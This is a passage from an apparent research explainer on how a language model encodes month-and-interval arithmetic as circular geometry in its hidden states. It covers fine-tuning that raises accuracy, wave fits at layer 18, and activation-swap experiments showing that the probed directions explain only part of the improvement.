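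Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 71.9%, and training on the geometry alone raised it to 73.3%. Both versions were trained only on questions with sums up to 24, which make up 210 of the 1,074, but the improvement extended well beyond those questions. Even if the model trained on the geometry got all 210 right, it must have answered about 67% of the questions with larger sums correctly. The original model answered at most 38% of those correctly, because part of its score came from questions with sums up to 12, all of which it got right.

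Ordinary fine-tuning also made the waves more regular, although it did not explicitly target regularity. For the sum, the R² of the base-10 wave fit at layer 18 rose by an average of 0.23 across the two trained versions, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. This is consistent with the waves being useful for the task.

An experiment by Todd and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They put the improved positions on the circles from a trained model into the original one, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than after a swap along random directions. When they swapped the 16 directions in which the two models' hidden states differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. Evidently, training on the circles had also changed other directions, and those changes contributed more to the improvement in accuracy.

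This result is consistent with how strongly Feucht and colleagues had to steer the model. In both studies, the directions found by probes seem to cover only part of what the model uses. The timing of the swap may also have mattered. The model has already combined the month and the interval by the end of layer 18, and Feucht and colleagues found that swapping the month there has much less effect. If Todd and colleagues made their swap after the feedforward block, the cleaner waves would have arrived too late to change the sum. Repeating the swap just before that block would show whether cleaner waves can correct the model's answers on their own.
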